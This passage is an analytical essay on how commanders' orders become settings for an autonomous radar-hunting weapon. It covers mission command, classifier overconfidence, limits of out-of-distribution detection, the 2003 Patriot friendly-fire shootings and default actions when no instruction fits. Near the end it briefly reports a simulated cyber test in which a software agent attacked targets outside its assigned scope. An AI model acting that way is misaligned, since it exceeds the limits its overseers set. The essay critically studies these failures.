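A defender of Hart can reply that the rule clearly covers the memorial, and that whether to make an exception is a further question. This reply has some force for laws, because people who have never met the lawmaker have to plan their lives around the published wording and need it to mean what it appears to mean. It has much less force for orders, because a commander gives them to a few subordinates who usually know what the operation is for.

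### What a mission order leaves open

Many armed forces now write orders so that subordinates will know their purpose. This approach, called *mission command*, descends from the Prussian practice of *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine of 2024, which defines the commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". According to the same doctrine, mission command is impossible without the commander's intent. Orders then follow the principle "what not how", giving the result, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the subordinate chooses how to achieve the result.

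A commander could use this principle to rewrite the order in the radar hunt as "Our aircraft will cross this area in two hours. Make sure that its air-defence radars cannot threaten them." A human subordinate can see from this that capturing a radar would work as well as destroying it, and that a radar already under friendly control can be left alone.

The U.S. Army's manual on mission command, *ADP 6-0*, uses Ulysses Grant's 1864 orders to William Sherman as an example. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could, but left the plan of campaign to him. According to a maxim in Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, the higher the authority, the shorter and more general its orders, and each lower level adds whatever precision seems necessary. If an autonomous weapon is at the bottom of the chain,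 the launch crew has to add all the precision the orders still lack.

Mission command also requires subordinates to depart from the plan in some circumstances. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a commercial summary of the Army manual, gives examples such as an impassable route, an enemy who behaves unexpectedly and supplies that run out too fast. The subordinate on the spot often understands such problems better than headquarters. Australian doctrine makes initiative a duty, but calls it "disciplined" because the subordinate must keep to the commander's intent. Roughly, subordinates should depart from the plan when it no longer serves its purpose, they cannot get new orders in time, and they can stay within the limits the commander set.

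These limits make modern mission command narrower than *Auftragstaktik*, the German concept it came from. According to an older U.S. Army manual, *ADRP 6-0* (2012), *Auftragstaktik* obliged German officers to do whatever the situation required "as they personally saw it". Practice also doesn't always match doctrine, and Hepworth and colleagues cite research showing that Western armed forces differ considerably in how they apply mission command.

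On this view, a soldier can depart from the letter of an order and still follow it. If soldiers ordered to attack a radar leave it alone because they know friendly troops have captured it, they are acting on the commander's reason for giving the order.

### What would the commander have said?

Mission command suggests a test for what an order requires in a situation it does not cover. Under this test, the order requires whatever the commander would say if the recipient could reach them at that moment and describe the situation accurately. The commander's answer has to explain what the original order meant. Otherwise, a commander who had changed their mind could retroactively change its meaning.

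The test works best in variant C, where any commander would say to leave the captured radar alone and a competent subordinate would know this without asking.

In variant A, the commander would probably say to hold fire until the crew has moved away and then destroy the truck, because the aircraft still need the radar out of action. A brutal commander might say to strike at once. The test would then correctly identify what that commander's order required, but the strike would still be wrong. A subordinate can use the test to work out what an order means, but not to decide whether to carry it out.

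The answer in variant B is less certain. The commander approved a limit on civilian harm as well as a deadline, so the natural choice is to wait, and to leave the radar intact if the civilians stay. But if the aircraft will come within range in twenty minutes and nobody can warn them, some commanders would reconsider a limit they had set more strictly than the law requires. The right choice depends on how the commander ranks the two instructions, and the protocol does not record that ranking.

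In variant D, the commander's answer depends on how the weapon describes the object. Nobody would order an attack on something described as a crane, but the weapon cannot describe it that way. The most it could report is a warm, heavy truck with a tall mast inside the search area, and the commander would probably answer that this was what it was looking for. The same would happen in variant C if the weapon reported only what its sensors showed. A weapon could therefore have a perfect model of the commander's wishes and still strike both vehicles.

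### Where the test gives no answer

The commander may have no view on whether the order covers a new case. Lieber noticed that speakers who are asked about a series of slightly different cases usually become unsure how far they meant a remark to go. Suppose that the enemy has left the area, and staff from a civilian airfield are using an abandoned military radar to guide a relief flight. The commander has never thought about this. If asked, the commander would have to make a new decision, which might depend on which adviser was in the room, so the answer would not show what the order had meant.

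Cumming's will presents the same difficulty. The old man had no wish about a boy he had never heard of, so a judge who awards the boy the money is choosing the outcome that best fits the will's purpose. A subordinate who interprets an order this way may be right, but is using their own judgment in the commander's name.

Even commanders who would have definite views may disagree. In variant B, one careful commander might accept the risk to the aircraft while another would not. If the test is what the particular commander who gave the order would have said, what the weapon should do depends on that person's temperament, and it is unclear what it should do if a more cautious officer takes over while it is in the air. The test could instead be what a *reasonable* commander would have said. This rules out reckless answers, but it does not choose between two reasonable ones, and it asks what a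 commander should have ordered rather than what this commander did order.

A third difficulty arises when the purpose of an order lapses. Suppose headquarters cancels the flight ten minutes after launch. The weapon, which cannot receive the news, then finds an ordinary enemy radar with its crew at work. At launch, the commander would have said to strike a radar like this one. If asked now, the commander might still want it destroyed, because an enemy radar is worth destroying anyway, or might see no point in killing its crew.

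Acting on a wider purpose does not remove this difficulty. The flight served some larger operation, which served the campaign, which served the war. A subordinate who acts only on the immediate purpose will sometimes carry on with a pointless mission. But one who acts on the widest purpose is no longer limited by the order, because nearly anything might help to win the war. Human subordinates usually choose a sensible purpose between these extremes, but the order does not specify which one.

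### Recording the answers in advance

A commander who cannot be reached during a mission could answer as many questions as possible beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes doing this formally through an *advance control directive*, which would govern an autonomous system during a specified period when people cannot communicate with it or intervene. The proposal is modelled on advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

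The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and experienced operators. They would run the mission repeatedly in simulation, slowing down events too fast for people to follow and speeding up those that take weeks. The signed directive would set out the missions it authorises, the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the legal obligations, who is responsible for what, and the commander's own goals and attitude to risk. During the mission, the system would compare what it senses with the directive's scenarios and carry out the actions they authorise. Devitt expects such orders to be far more detailed than orders for people, which are meant to leave room for interpretation.

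In the radar hunt, for example, a planning team would very probably ask what the weapon should do if civilians are near the radar when time is running out. The commander could then record that the limit on harm takes priority over the deadline, which would close the gap in variant B. This decision would also settle whose attitude to risk applies, at least until somebody else takes command. A rule to hold fire whenever anyone stands outside the truck would protect the crew in variant A, but the enemy could learn to defeat it by posting a soldier beside every radar.

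The directive would help much less with the other two variants. An exception for captured radars would make no difference, since the weapon's sensors cannot detect who is driving. The team might remove a known building site from the search area, but it could not do the same for a crane that arrived after launch. Devitt gives a similar example, in which a trained sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when it has really detected cardboard cut-outs of wheels, put up by the enemy to fool it. The weapon would then apply even a perfect directive on trucks to the cardboard. Devitt also notes that researchers have compared the "frame problem", working out which facts are relevant to a situation, with the problem of getting an AI system to recognise when its own output is untrustworthy.

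Devitt acknowledges evidence that advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but says there is much more evidence that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and even long conversations rarely cover what eventually happens. Devitt warns that people who want to use autonomous systems in war should take these failures seriously, but points out that designers can restrict a machine to a small set of functions that may be easier to plan for. Patients may also change their minds about what they agreed to, a problem that does not arise with a machine.

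Doctors and relatives read a care directive at the bedside, and if it does not fit the case, they can ask what the patient would have wanted. An advance control directive has no such reader, which makes medicine's record with directives more worrying. Devitt also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where British commanders relied on a detailed, phased plan instead of mission orders and came close to disaster. A detailed plan for a machine could fail in the same way, with no subordinate on the spot to rescue it.

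The directive therefore narrows the gap for situations that planners can foresee and the sensors can recognise. For other situations, it moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, when people have time to think but do not yet know what the weapon will encounter. Lieber's point about the eight specifications also applies, since every new entry may need further entries to explain it.

### Giving the machine the commander's intent

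In an April 2026 paper, Hepworth and colleagues use Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" but propose something closer to ordinary mission command. The commander would give the machine a purpose and some limits and let it work out what to do, rather than list permitted actions for many scenarios.

In one fictional example, a robot vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly concealed route, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and asks it to report back with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle first slows down because it is raising too much dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent and is within its limits. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but it is in a radio dead zone, so it takes the detour without waiting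 for an answer. The message reaches the commander partway through the detour, and the commander approves.

In the story, nobody has programmed the vehicle for that situation, and it works out its response from the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a human team. In a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army, Robert Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether machines could work with a commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues change this to "yes", and also judge that machines can show disciplined initiative within set bounds.

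A fictional vehicle's good decision in a fictional emergency does not show that engineers could build such a vehicle. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the capability is fictional and that a real one would need the intent in a form a machine can process. They also write that researchers have so far measured only the human side of "shared understanding" and have not defined the machine's side. Their revised verdict therefore seems premature.

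The example is also easier than the radar hunt because software can compare time, exposure and distance, and the commander has already ranked concealment above speed. The commander can still approve a detour halfway through, but nobody can cancel a strike after the warhead has gone off.

Above all, the vehicle succeeds by exceeding a limit for the sake of the mission. Suppose engineers gave the radar-hunting weapon the same freedom in variant B. With the aircraft approaching and no way to call the commander, it might exceed its limit on civilian harm because it gave more weight to the mission's purpose. Hepworth and colleagues want legal and ethical guardrails that would presumably prevent this. But someone then has to decide which limits are guardrails and which the weapon may exceed, and that depends on why the commander set each one. A soldier would not treat a ban on killing civilians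 like an estimate of travel time, even if the order expressed both as numbers. Unless the weapon can make that distinction itself, people have to write it into the protocol before launch.

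## How an order becomes machine instructions, and how they run out

In the radar hunt, the commander's order is to destroy the air-defence radar vehicles in an area within two hours. The weapon cannot act on that sentence, so the launch crew must turn it into five settings: a target profile, a confidence threshold, an area, a time limit and a limit on expected civilian harm. Each setting keeps what a sensor, a map or a clock can check, but omits something a human subordinate would have taken for granted.

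### From the order to five settings

The crew begins with the target profile. The commander uses "air-defence radar vehicles" to mean enemy vehicles that could help to shoot down aircraft. The profile replaces this meaning with an outline and a heat pattern, which are good evidence of a vehicle's type but no evidence of who owns it. The requirement that the vehicle belong to the enemy is therefore lost at the first step, which is how the captured radar in variant C becomes a target. The profile also leaves out the people around a vehicle, since it describes only the truck.

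Real vehicles rarely match a profile exactly because of mud, trees and odd viewing angles. The software scores how well each object matches, and the weapon attacks only objects that score above a *confidence threshold*. Raising the threshold makes the weapon attack fewer things that are not radars, but also miss more radars. Commanders do not usually say how many trucks they would accept hitting by mistake for each radar destroyed, so the crew cannot work out the threshold from the order. In practice, an engineer may have set it as a default value years before the mission.

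A weapon with a single threshold also takes no account of how bad a mistake would be. A wooden decoy and an occupied crane might both score 90 per cent as targets, but attacking the decoy wastes a warhead, while attacking the crane kills its driver. A soldier who was 90 per cent sure would want to know what else the object could be.

The crew can easily program the area and the time limit, but not the reason for them. The commander drew the square because aircraft are going to cross it. The weapon will ignore a radar 200 metres outside the line even if that radar can track the aircraft, and it will attack a radar inside the line even if a ridge blocks that radar's view of the route. The commander set the two-hour limit because the aircraft should be safely across by then. If they take off an hour late, the weapon will stop searching for radars while the aircraft still need protection.

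When the crew turns an order into machine instructions, it loses the most meaning in setting the limit on civilian harm. Proportionality weighs that harm against the military advantage of each attack, which can change during a mission. Destroying the last working radar might open the whole route, while destroying one of five might make little difference. A fixed limit assumes the same military advantage for every radar, so the software only has to estimate the harm. That estimate depends on what the sensor can detect, and it may leave out a family asleep under a tarpaulin.

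US policy addresses part of this problem. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time frame and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or get more input from an operator. Senior officials must also check that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target.

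The directive also defines mistakes by what people intended. An "unintended engagement" is force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, so the strike in variant C would count as one even though it satisfies every setting the crew loaded. The directive lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as a cause of failure, alongside jamming and coding errors. It requires designers to reduce such failures to acceptable levels, not eliminate them, while the weapon still does its job, and it notes that a weapon that never attacked anything would not meet this standard.

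### Written rules and trained classifiers

One way to build a target profile is to write out its conditions. For a radar vehicle, these might be a length of 8 to 12 metres, a mast at least 6 metres tall and a hot engine at the front. A reviewer who compared this list with a catalogue of civilian vehicles might notice before launch that some cranes also fit it. But a written rule is rigid, and if the radar's crew folds the mast down, the vehicle no longer fits. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years, calls algorithms "brittle" if they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

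The other way is to train a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Engineers collect thousands of labelled images, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly agree with theirs. A good classifier can recognize a truck that is half hidden or seen from an unusual angle, even if nobody wrote a rule for such cases. But nobody chose the features it relies on, and engineers cannot simply read them off the numbers. It may identify a radar by its mast, or by the bare ground on which most of the radars in the training images stood. Engineers have to infer which from tests, so they face Kripke's puzzle again about what a record of correct answers establishes.

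The classifier's behavior therefore depends heavily on its training images. *MSTAR* is a standard collection of vehicle images made with radar instead of a heat camera. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) describes it as covering ten types of military vehicle, recorded from an aircraft at four downward viewing angles. A classifier trained on MSTAR alone would have no example of a civilian crane, and its examples would cover very few of the ways a vehicle can look on a battlefield.

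Larger collections help, and *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) introduces a set of vehicle images ten times the size of earlier ones, with more varied scenes and recording conditions. Engineers can also simulate vehicles that they cannot photograph, but simulated images differ from real ones enough that *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network* uses a mix of the two to test how a classifier handles unfamiliar data. Even a large collection includes only vehicles that somebody thought to record or simulate.

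### Four kinds of gap

Each of the four variants of the radar hunt involves a different kind of gap. A gap is *recognised* if the weapon detects it and *unrecognised* if the weapon treats it as an ordinary case.

| Kind of gap | Variant | Does the weapon detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction mentions the feature that matters | A: the radar's crew has surrendered | No |
| Two instructions conflict | B: civilians shelter beside the radar as time runs out | Yes, if its sensor picks out the civilians |
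| An instruction applies by its wording but defeats its purpose | C: friendly troops have captured the radar | No |
| The input is unlike the training data but passes as normal | D: the object is a crane | Only if a separate check flags it |

In variant B, the weapon can detect the gap using settings it already has. It compares its estimate of civilian harm with the limit and the elapsed time with the deadline, and finds that it cannot satisfy both. The designers can therefore specify a default action for the weapon to take when it detects a gap, such as breaking off the attack.

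In variant A, the protocol contains no setting for surrender, so the software has nothing to compare. A rule to hold fire whenever people stand near the truck would make this a recognised gap, though a crude one, because the weapon would detect the people but not their surrender.

In variant C, the weapon's own sensor cannot detect that the truck has changed hands, so that information has to come from another source. The troops who captured the truck might fix a beacon to the roof that identified it as friendly, if they had one and the weapon could receive its signal. Whether the weapon identified the truck as friendly would then depend on the beacon working.

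In both variants C and D, the weapon registers a radar vehicle and attacks, but the two errors call for different remedies. In C the profile correctly identified a radar, and the mistake was assuming that every radar in the area belonged to the enemy. In D the profile itself was wrong, and better training data or a better sensor might have helped.

### Why a crane gets a confident label

A classifier often does not return a low score for something outside its training, because of how it calculates confidence.

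Suppose that engineers have trained the weapon's classifier on three categories: radar vehicles, tanks and cargo trucks. For each image, the classifier first computes a raw score for each category. It then converts these scores into percentages with a formula called *softmax*, in which $z_k$ is the raw score for category $k$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the crane scores 6 for radar vehicle, 1 for tank and 2 for cargo truck, the formula gives radar vehicle about 98 per cent. The three percentages always add up to 100, so nothing is left for "none of these". The 98 per cent means that if the object is one of the three, it is almost certainly a radar vehicle. It is easy to misread this as a 98 per cent chance that the object is a radar vehicle.

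The confidence depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Scores of 1, −4 and −3 would also give 98 per cent, because each is 5 lower than before. An object that barely resembles a radar can therefore get the same confidence as a perfect example if it resembles a tank or a cargo truck even less.

The crane scores well for radar vehicle because training favours features that separate the known categories. A tall upright structure separates radar vehicles from tanks and cargo trucks very well, and the crane's raised boom is one too. Nothing in training required the classifier to tell a boom from a mast. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example. A classifier trained only to tell trucks from cars may confidently label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

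### What detectors of unfamiliar inputs can do

Designers can add a second program that checks whether an input resembles the training data. Researchers call inputs that differ significantly from that data *out-of-distribution*, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) applies the term to whole categories absent from training, such as the crane. The detector scores each input for unfamiliarity and flags those above a threshold. Researchers often rate detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

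Most detectors measure either how uncertain the classifier is about its label or how far the input lies from the training examples. Detectors that use distance calculate it from the classifier's *features*, the internal measurements it computes before it assigns a label.

Both kinds can do well on standard tests. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), several detectors consistently scored well at separating a common set of small photographs from various kinds of unfamiliar image. They did much worse at identifying which kind of unfamiliar image they had flagged. This would matter for a weapon because dirt on the lens, a new model of enemy radar or a civilian crane might each trigger a flag, and a commander would want the weapon to respond differently to each.

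Li and colleagues found that detectors did much worse on harder tests. They took 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and set the detection threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed as normal. With detectors based on uncertainty, an average of over 60 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed. Detectors based on features can fail too. When the researchers trained a small classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, one of these detectors got an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

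These detectors also flag familiar inputs. A photograph of several familiar objects can have more than one correct label, which makes the classifier uncertain. Similarly, a genuine radar parked half behind a tank might trigger the detector, while a crane standing alone in a field might not.

According to Li and colleagues, the methods fail because being unsure which known label fits is different from facing something that belongs to no known category. They tested several popular remedies and found limits to each:

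- Engineers can add an "anything else" category. The researchers trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then correctly set aside bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Adding cranes to the weapon's training would probably help with cranes, but somebody has to think of cranes first.
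- They can train the classifier to be uncertain about a varied collection of outside images. This improved detection on most tests, but it also cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 per cent. A weapon trained this way might hesitate at the crane and also fail to recognise a real radar in fog.
- They can measure how much several plausible versions of the classifier disagree. With more training data the versions agree more closely, even about objects that none of them was built to classify, so this signal gets weaker as the classifier improves.
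- They can use bigger models and more data. This helps, but slowly. Even with the largest model in the study, no detector relying on its features could come within 5 points of a perfect score on a hard test.

Programs that model the familiar data directly, including a modern image generator, did not solve the problem either. Training on a very wide range of categories does generally improve detection, and the researchers think it is useful.

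Li and colleagues conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. This may be too strong as practical advice, since a detector that catches a minority of unfamiliar objects would still prevent some wrong strikes. Their experiments also used mainly photographs, and a military system that combined several sensors might do better. But no detector can recover information that the sensor never recorded, so if the crane and the radar produce identical readings, as in variant D, no software can tell them apart. A detector can help only if the readings differ in some way that the classifier ignores.

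### How many detections are right

Even a good classifier can be wrong about half of the objects it picks out, because most of the vehicles in an area are not targets. An invented example shows how. The search area holds 5 enemy radar vehicles and 200 other vehicles. In tests, the classifier detected 95 per cent of radar vehicles and raised a false alarm for 2 per cent of everything else. If it checks every vehicle once, we can expect:

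- 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 true detections
- 200 × 0.02 = 4 false detections

Of the 8.75 detections, 4.75 are right, or 54 per cent. A commander who heard "95 per cent detection and 2 per cent false alarms" would probably expect far better. For 95 per cent of detections to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 800.

The crew could raise the confidence threshold. Suppose this lowered the detection rate to 80 per cent and the false alarm rate to 0.5 per cent. There would then be 4 true detections and 1 false one, so 80 per cent of detections would be correct, but on average one radar in the area would survive to threaten the aircraft. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how the commander weighs the risk to the aircraft against the risk to the other vehicles, which the order did not specify.

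All of this assumes that the area resembles the test range. Now suppose that 20 of the 200 other vehicles are of an unfamiliar type, such as cranes, and that 30 per cent of these cause false alarms:

- 180 × 0.02 = 3.6 false detections from familiar vehicles
- 20 × 0.30 = 6 false detections from unfamiliar ones

There are now 9.6 false detections and still 4.75 true ones, so only 33 per cent of all detections are correct. The testers' figure of 2 per cent was accurate for the vehicles they tested, but nobody could have calculated the 30 per cent without knowing that there would be cranes.

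Adding a detector improves the figures a little. If it passes 95 per cent of familiar vehicles and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, roughly the rates in Li and colleagues' harder tests, about 4.5 true and 7 false detections remain, so 39 per cent of detections are correct. Even this is optimistic for a detector based on uncertainty, because the weapon attacks only objects it labels with high confidence, and such a detector flags only objects the weapon labels with low confidence. The crane passes both checks because it scores 98 per cent.

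### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented real cases involve Patriot, the US Army's surface-to-air missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft within two weeks, killing three people. Hawley explains that Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator has to authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In automatic mode it is a supervised autonomous weapon. These cases show how classification rules can fail in situations they were not written for, but they do not show what a weapon does entirely on its own, because people were at the controls both times.

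The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The computer relied on the aircraft's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" signal. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available around the world. According to the inquiry, they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat in Iraq.

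The battery crew saw only a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent the friend-or-foe signal and got no reply, probably because a power failure had disabled the Tornado's equipment without warning its crew. The battery could send an encrypted form of the signal, but nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler form that all coalition aircraft were using. The battery crew had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

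The crew also could not easily ask anyone, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. When the inquiry says the battery was operating "autonomously", it means that the unit, rather than the machine, was working largely alone. The inquiry judged that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew identify the Tornado as friendly.

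The Tornado is closest to the crane in variant D of the radar hunt, although the criteria here were programmed rules rather than learned in training. Nobody on the ground or in the air recognised the gap. Procedures existed for aircraft whose friend-or-foe equipment had failed, but the Tornado's crew could use them only if they knew theirs had failed.

The battery's crew also followed their rules. In a statement to Parliament, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) said the battery misidentified the Tornado "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". The inquiry listed those rules among the contributory factors because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft the system had misclassified. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US investigators found no negligence by the crew, and nobody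 faced charges or discipline.

The British recommendations dealt mostly with equipment and coordination. The inquiry asked for research into how the Tornado's friend-or-foe system could fail and for closer planning of airspace use. The senior RAF commander who reviewed its report added that every aircraft should have its system checked by radio after take-off, and that the cockpit should display a warning for every type of failure.

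After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries wanted them only to prepare, and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, making a launcher ready allowed it to fire at once. An interceptor launched at the false track and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

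In this case, the people involved took "ready" to mean one step short of firing. The system was in a mode without that step, so the order lost its intended meaning when it became a machine instruction.

US Central Command's account is somewhat different. Its published summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the crews at the other stations more confident, and the command centre then ordered two launches. The summary did not explain the cause of the original error. Hawley, who worked on the Army's later study of the shootings, offers an explanation, but he was writing more than a decade afterwards and largely from personal experience. On either account, agreement between several stations was not the independent check it seemed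 to be.

Accounts of what happened to those involved also differ, though they may be compatible. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the directing officer for failing to abort the attack after launch. Hawley considers this unfair hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He does not say whether the officer received the reprimand.

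The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war as a whole a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Over the same period, it hit allied aircraft twice in about 41,000 coalition sorties, or roughly once in 20,000, a far lower error rate than in the invented example. Even so, two of its eleven engagements hit allied aircraft, because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

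The board found that the friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that a battery could be "very much alone", and that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended fixing the identification system, sharing more information between air-defence systems and giving operators more control over major actions. Hawley writes that the Air Force had already stopped Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, after the second shooting. The Army later added oversight and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 he reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

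Mistakes like these have continued. Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15s in early March 2026, and days later New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that neither government had yet explained how. The US Navy has disclosed more about how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. Both crew members ejected safely, and a missile missed a second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Unlike the Patriot crew in Kuwait, the Gettysburg's crew could hear the aircraft they were endangering. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio told them, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire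 for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

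## Stopping, asking or carrying on when no instruction fits

The officer in charge of the watch on the USS Gettysburg could have ordered the ship to cease fire at any point. Nobody can give that order to an autonomous weapon without a radio link. When such a weapon detects a situation its instructions don't cover, it takes its *default action*, which somebody chose long before the mission, possibly with a different enemy in mind.

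The weapon might abort the attack, hold fire and ask an operator, apply the instruction that fits best, act on what it infers the commander wanted, or strike anyway. Variant B, in which civilians shelter beside the radar with twenty minutes left, is the best test of these options because the weapon can detect that no instruction fits. In variants C and D, the choice among them makes no difference because the weapon registers an ordinary radar and strikes.

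### Aborting and asking

To abort, a weapon needs only limits that its software can check and a safe way to end the flight. A loitering weapon might return to base if it has enough fuel and is designed to land. Otherwise it has to crash or blow itself up, and its map has to show a place where this will not hurt anyone.

The obvious drawback in variant B is that the radar survives. Jamming makes this worse because the weapon cannot report that it aborted. A commander who hears nothing might assume that the strike succeeded and send the aircraft into range of a working radar. If a weapon aborts by default, its users therefore also need a rule, such as treating every radar as intact until someone confirms that it isn't.

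An aborted attack can still count as following the order in the weaker, causal sense. A soldier who finds the radar but stops at a limit the commander set has followed the order. Similarly, if the weapon turns away because of the commander's limit on civilian harm, the order has guided it throughout, even though the attack was not completed. But if the manufacturer had programmed the weapon to turn back from any blurred image and never told the launch crew, the weapon would be carrying out the manufacturer's policy when it turned back, and the commander would have launched something different from what they had in mind.

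Holding fire and asking is closest to what a careful subordinate would do. It requires a working link to someone with the authority to answer, enough fuel to circle, and a target that stays where it is. It also takes time, and the weapon's transmission may give away its position.

Asking the operator also lets the enemy stop the weapon with a jammer. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this as the shared weakness of today's drones. Most crash or drift off course if jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link to the operator. The weapon in the radar hunt can keep flying without a link, but it would get no answer. It would hold until its time or fuel ran out, so a weapon that asks by default always needs another default as well.

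When an operator does answer, the quality of the answer depends on what the weapon reports. In variant B, a useful report must include how many people are beside the truck, whether they seem to be leaving, and how many minutes remain. If the commander then approves the strike, that approval is a new order, which the weapon carries out instead of the original.

### Stretching a rule or guessing the purpose

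The weapon can apply the nearest rule only if it can measure how similar two situations are. Suppose the protocol in variant A does not mention surrender but has two rules about people near a radar. It permits a strike when crew members are at work there and forbids one when a group of civilians is present. Three people with raised hands resemble the crew in number, clothing and position, but they resemble civilians in that they are not operating anything. Software that compares numbers and positions would classify them as crew, and the weapon would strike. A human observer would know what the two rules are for, and so would see that the raised hands matter most.

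As in Kripke's puzzle, the existing rules can be extended to a new case in several ways, and the weapon will apply one that its designers may never have considered. Trained classifiers do this constantly, even though nobody chose it as the default. For example, a classifier labels the crane in variant D a radar vehicle.

The main drawback of letting the weapon carry on is that nobody can predict which cases it will treat as alike. It could be said to follow the order if it judged similarity in a way the commander would accept, but unless somebody checked this before launch, it would match the commander's judgment only by luck.

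Acting on inferred intent requires much more capable technology. The weapon would need a usable description of the order's purpose, a ranking of the commander's limits, and sensors that can detect whatever matters to that purpose. CSIS describes the goal as a system that receives an objective and works out how to achieve it, including finding the target and choosing how to strike. CSIS says nobody has yet fielded a complete system of this kind, although Russia has come closest.

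The weapon could reach the objective by a route nobody authorised. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a software agent had attacked targets outside its assigned scope in a simulated cyber test. The test did not involve a weapon, but it shows that a capable system can pursue a task beyond the limits people set for it.

Testing whether a weapon infers intentions correctly is also harder than testing whether it stops at its limit on civilian harm. Testers can check the limit by putting the weapon in a situation that exceeds it, but to check its inferences they need situations nobody has listed, along with the right answer to each.

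This default has the strongest claim to count as following the order when the inference is correct, because the weapon does what a subordinate should do under mission command. If the inference is wrong, the weapon has done something nobody ordered, and without a communications link the commander only finds out afterwards.

### Striking anyway

Striking anyway needs no extra equipment or information. A weapon may have this default by accident. If the engineers forgot that the deadline and the limit on harm could conflict, the outcome in variant B might depend on which of the two the software checks last.

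Armed forces sometimes deliberately choose whether human crews fire or hold fire by default. In US air-defence doctrine, a commander who declares "weapons free" allows crews to fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, including unidentified aircraft. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have positively identified as hostile.

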